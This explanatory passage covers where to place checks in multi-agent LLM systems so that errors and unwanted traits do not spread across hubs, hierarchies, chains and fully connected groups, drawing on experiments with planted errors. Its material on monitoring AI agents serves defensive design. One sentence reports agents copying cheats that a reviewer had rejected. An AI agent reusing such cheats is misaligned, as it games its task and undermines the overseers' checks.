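If every agent in a hub-and-spoke system is equally likely to be the source of a behavior, checking what the hub receives and checking what it sends are equally effective. Either check lowers the average number of adopters from 1.47 to 0.57. A developer who worries mainly about the orchestrator at the hub should check the instructions it sends, using something other than the orchestrator.

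In a hierarchy, team leaders are the best place to stop a trait that starts with a worker, because the trait must pass through a leader to reach anyone else. A check at the top manager protects the other teams but not the worker's own teammates. Leaders can't stop a trait that starts above them unless they also check their manager's instructions.

**In a chain**, direct evidence favors checking early. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in the output of the first of four agents that together wrote financial reports. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report, compared with 58.4% with a check after the last agent and 16.2% with checks at all three handoffs. The check at the first handoff caught 75.4% of the errors, nearly as many as all three checks (76.9%). At that point, the next agent had not yet calculated growth rates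 from the wrong figures, and the writer had not yet built explanations on them.

The comparison makes late checks look weaker than they are. The check after the last agent could report errors but not correct them, so it was unlikely to reduce how many survived. The check at the third handoff caught only 10.7%, partly because earlier checks had already removed many errors. In a separate test without earlier checks, GPT-4o flagged 72% of the errors in the first agent's output and 51% in the last agent's. A final check that can send work back could therefore be useful, especially for errors that arise late, which this experiment did not include.

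Catching an error also does not guarantee that it will be corrected. In about a third of the cases that the checks caught, the next agent left out the wrong number but did not use the right one. Waiting for visible symptoms would often be too slow, since *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in failed runs the first symptom appeared a median of five steps after the error originated.

**In a fully connected group**, no single agent stands between the others. Blocking three-quarters of transmissions on all 78 links would lower the average from 11.6 adopters to fewer than three, but every agent would have to check everything it reads. If the group works through a shared record, checking new work once before it enters the record could have the same effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests keeping each claim's source and status attached to it. Labels alone are weak protection,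 though, because Vaid found that agents still copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected but left in the record. Hiding rejected work and posting warnings early should therefore work better. Experiments support early warnings, but nobody has tested hiding rejected work.

Checkers can share the weaknesses of the agents they check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents on the same model tend to have the same blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting one another. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that workers who rely on the same faulty source can all reach the same wrong answer. A hub or team leader that checks only close votes would let that answer through. Adding evaluators can dilute one evaluator's influence, but checking against independent evidence is more likely to catch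 a mistake that they all share.
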